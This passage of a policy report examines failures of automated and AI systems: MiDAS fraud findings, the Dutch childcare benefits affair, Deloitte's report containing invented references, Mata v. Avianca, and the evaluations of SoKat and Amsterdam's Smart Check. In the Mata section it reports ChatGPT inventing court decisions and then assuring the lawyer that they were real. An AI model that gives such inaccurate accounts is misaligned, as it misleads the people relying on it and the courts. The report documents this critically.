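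Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it introduced in 2013. MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter and treated a mismatch with the worker's own reports as possible fraud. It then sent questions to workers, often through online accounts they no longer checked. If they did not reply in time, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without human review. Those found guilty had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

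The agency believed that these people had lied. Its own review, which it finished in 2017, reached a very different conclusion.

| How the agency had decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The second row is evidence that adding a person may not solve the problem, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Claimants bore most of the harm. The state seized their wages and tax refunds, and some went bankrupt.

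A small test would have revealed the problem. If 85% of findings are wrong, an experienced investigator who checks 20 of them at random should expect to find 17 mistakes, and the chance of finding 10 or fewer is below one in a thousand. The agency could have done this in a few days before sending the first notice.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past applications for childcare benefit to score new ones by how likely they were to contain errors. Staff investigated those with high scores. The model counts as AI by most definitions. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

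The model contributed to people's ruin by sending them to officials who applied an extremely strict rule. Suppose a parent received €10,000 in benefit and had to contribute €1,000 to childcare herself, but could prove that she had paid only €900. She might have to repay the whole €10,000 rather than an amount in proportion to the missing €100. Officials also treated many parents as fraudsters over missing signatures or small mistakes, and often would not tell them what they had done wrong.

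Tax officials believed that high-scoring applicants were more likely to be cheating and that the law required full repayment. To test the first belief, they could have investigated a random sample of all applications as well as the high-scoring ones. Without one, they would find errors mainly among the people they chose to investigate, which would make the model look right even if other applicants made just as many errors. They could also have compared how often the model wrongly flagged applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

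No test of the model would have exposed the repayment rule, because even a perfectly accurate model would have sent parents with small errors to officials who demanded everything back. To find the problem, someone would have had to follow a sample of families from the score to the final bill and ask whether the result was reasonable.

Tens of thousands of parents, many with an immigrant background, suffered. Families lost their homes, and authorities took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, though nobody has established how many of those removals the debts caused. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

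### Sources that did not exist

In more recent cases, language models produced the errors, and people could have caught them far more easily. In 2025 Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a judgment in a Robodebt case.

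Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but readers had reason to doubt it because they could no longer assume that anyone had read the supporting evidence.

It isn't publicly known who at Deloitte believed that the references were real, or whether anyone thought about it. The department evidently believed that it was paying for checked work. If looking up a reference takes two minutes, checking all 141 in the original report would take less than five hours, which is little time for a report at that price. The department bore some of the harm, as did the academics credited with work they never wrote. There is no evidence that the invented references harmed any jobseeker.

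Lawyers have made the same mistake in court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer filed a brief that cited six fake decisions generated by ChatGPT. He told the judge that he had thought ChatGPT was a search engine and had not realised it could produce fake cases. He had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. A search of any legal database would have shown within minutes that they did not exist.

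Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It grew from about 120 cases in May 2025 to more than 500 by November. Opponents waste time looking for cases that don't exist, judges have to sort out the confusion, and clients may pay for a worthless argument. The database includes only filings that somebody caught and a court then wrote about, so the true number must be higher. More lawyers now use AI and more judges look for its mistakes, so the rise doesn't show that lawyers are becoming more careless.

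### Officials who had been warned

In a failure of knowledge, the people in charge hold a false belief that a feasible test would have corrected. In a failure of will, somebody tells them about the problem and they carry on. A failure of knowledge can become a failure of will.

| Case | Kind of system | Early warning | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Fixed rules | Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law | Debts based on averages alone continued until November 2019 |
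| MiDAS | Fixed rules | Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015 | The agency stopped fully automated fraud findings later that year |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Learned model and a strict repayment rule | An internal legal adviser called for compensation in March 2017 | The strict rule lasted until October 2019 |
| Deloitte's report | Language model | None publicly known before publication | Deloitte corrected the report within about three months |
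| *Mata v. Avianca* | Language model | The airline's lawyers said in March 2023 that they could not find the cases | The lawyers stood by the cases until May |

Robodebt is the clearest case of an institution failing to act on warnings. Before the scheme began, officials had legal advice against using averaged income to calculate debts, but they did not make this problem clear when they put the proposal to ministers. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that heard appeals ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The department dropped those individual debts but kept using averages for other people. It did not challenge the rulings in court, where a judge could have settled the question for everyone. A better test would have changed little, because the people who could have stopped the scheme already had reason to know that it was unsound.

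The Dutch case is less clear. Managers set aside the legal adviser's memo about a group of about 300 families, and the national ombudsman criticised the authority over the same group in 2017. But the country's highest administrative court repeatedly upheld the strict repayment rule until 2019, so an official's belief that the law required full repayment was wrong but understandable. The court rulings do not excuse the use of nationality, which the courts had not approved.

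MiDAS looks more like a failure of knowledge at first, since nobody seems to have checked a sample before the agency began issuing notices. But people who had wrongly lost their wages were complaining long before the agency finished its review in 2017, and it could have started repaying them sooner.

In *Mata*, the judge fined the lawyers $5,000 and stressed that they had kept defending the fake cases after others had questioned them. He might have been far more lenient if they had admitted the mistake at once. A lawyer who files invented cases today has less excuse for not knowing the risk, because courts have punished this publicly for more than three years. Some of these lawyers probably still don't know, and others are in a hurry and hope that nobody will check.

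Ontario's purchase fits neither type neatly. The graders reported the errors in drug names, and nobody seems to have hidden them, but the scoring rules Supply Ontario had designed gave those errors very little weight. More tests would not have helped unless the agency had also decided in advance which errors would rule a product out.

The remedy depends on the type of failure. Tests and complete records help officials who don't know what a system does. When officials know and carry on, someone outside their chain of command has to be able to stop them, as a court can, or at least publish what they were told. OMB's rule that agencies must stop using unsafe AI is a partial remedy, because agencies decide which of their systems are high-impact and can grant themselves waivers. Publishing the waivers at least helps outsiders see which systems to examine.

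### Two systems that did not survive evaluation

The US Department of Veterans Affairs bought a system called SoKat to read veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts and alert crisis staff. It retired the system in January 2023, before putting it into production. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), officials had concluded that SoKat did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Existing tools were the right comparison, since a system can be accurate and still add nothing to what an organisation already has. But officials did not record what they had learned, even though the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

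Amsterdam ran a more thorough evaluation of Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications by how likely they were to need investigation. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The city knew about the childcare affair and tested the model for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants. The developers reduced these differences by adjusting the training data, and the city then piloted the model on live applications in 2023.

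In the pilot, the bias shifted, and the model wrongly flagged too many women and Dutch nationals. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city dropped it. The test on old data had not predicted how the model would behave with new applicants, so a city that relied on that test alone would have launched the model with false confidence.

Amsterdam could stop easily because it had not yet dismissed any caseworkers or promised any savings. Robodebt's expected savings were already in the government's budget, which made it much more awkward for officials to admit that the debts were not real.

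### Why known failures give no failure rate

All the failures above came to light because someone noticed them and had the means to pursue them. Most involve governments, which answer to auditors, parliaments and courts. A company that wrongly rejects job applicants may never face an inquiry, and the applicants may never learn that software was involved. Cases where an organisation underestimated AI almost never appear in this kind of evidence, because royal commissions don't investigate offices for failing to use a good tool.

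The audits are not representative either. GAO chose its 13 purchases for variety and warns against generalising from them. The Audit Office of NSW picked agencies because they had a lot to gain from AI. Auditors also mostly check whether an agency followed a procedure, which is easier than finding out whether its AI works. For example, the NSW auditors praise a programme that uses AI to look for drivers without seatbelts and has at least three people review each possible offence before anyone is fined. They don't report how often the software is wrong or how many of its mistakes the reviewers catch.

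Failures alone can't show that testing prevents failure. Suppose 1,000 agencies buy an AI system, 900 of them without a proper test, and 2% of each group end up in a scandal. That makes 18 scandals among the agencies that skipped the test and 2 among the rest. Someone who read only the inquiry reports would see that nine out of ten scandals involved no proper test, and might conclude that testing works, although it made no difference here.

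The individual cases are still good evidence of how things go wrong. Anyone can verify that averaging a woman's income creates a debt she does not owe, regardless of how her case was selected. Checking 20 fraud findings would probably have exposed MiDAS, because its error rate was so high. The same claim is weaker for the Dutch affair, because officials would have had to think of testing the repayment rule as well as the model, and the right test is much easier to name afterwards.

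To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need a list of every system in use, including those that work, with each system's test results and later problems. Complete inventories could provide a starting point. The IRS's inventory in June 2025 was too incomplete for this, because some systems were missing and some entries did not show whether the system was running.
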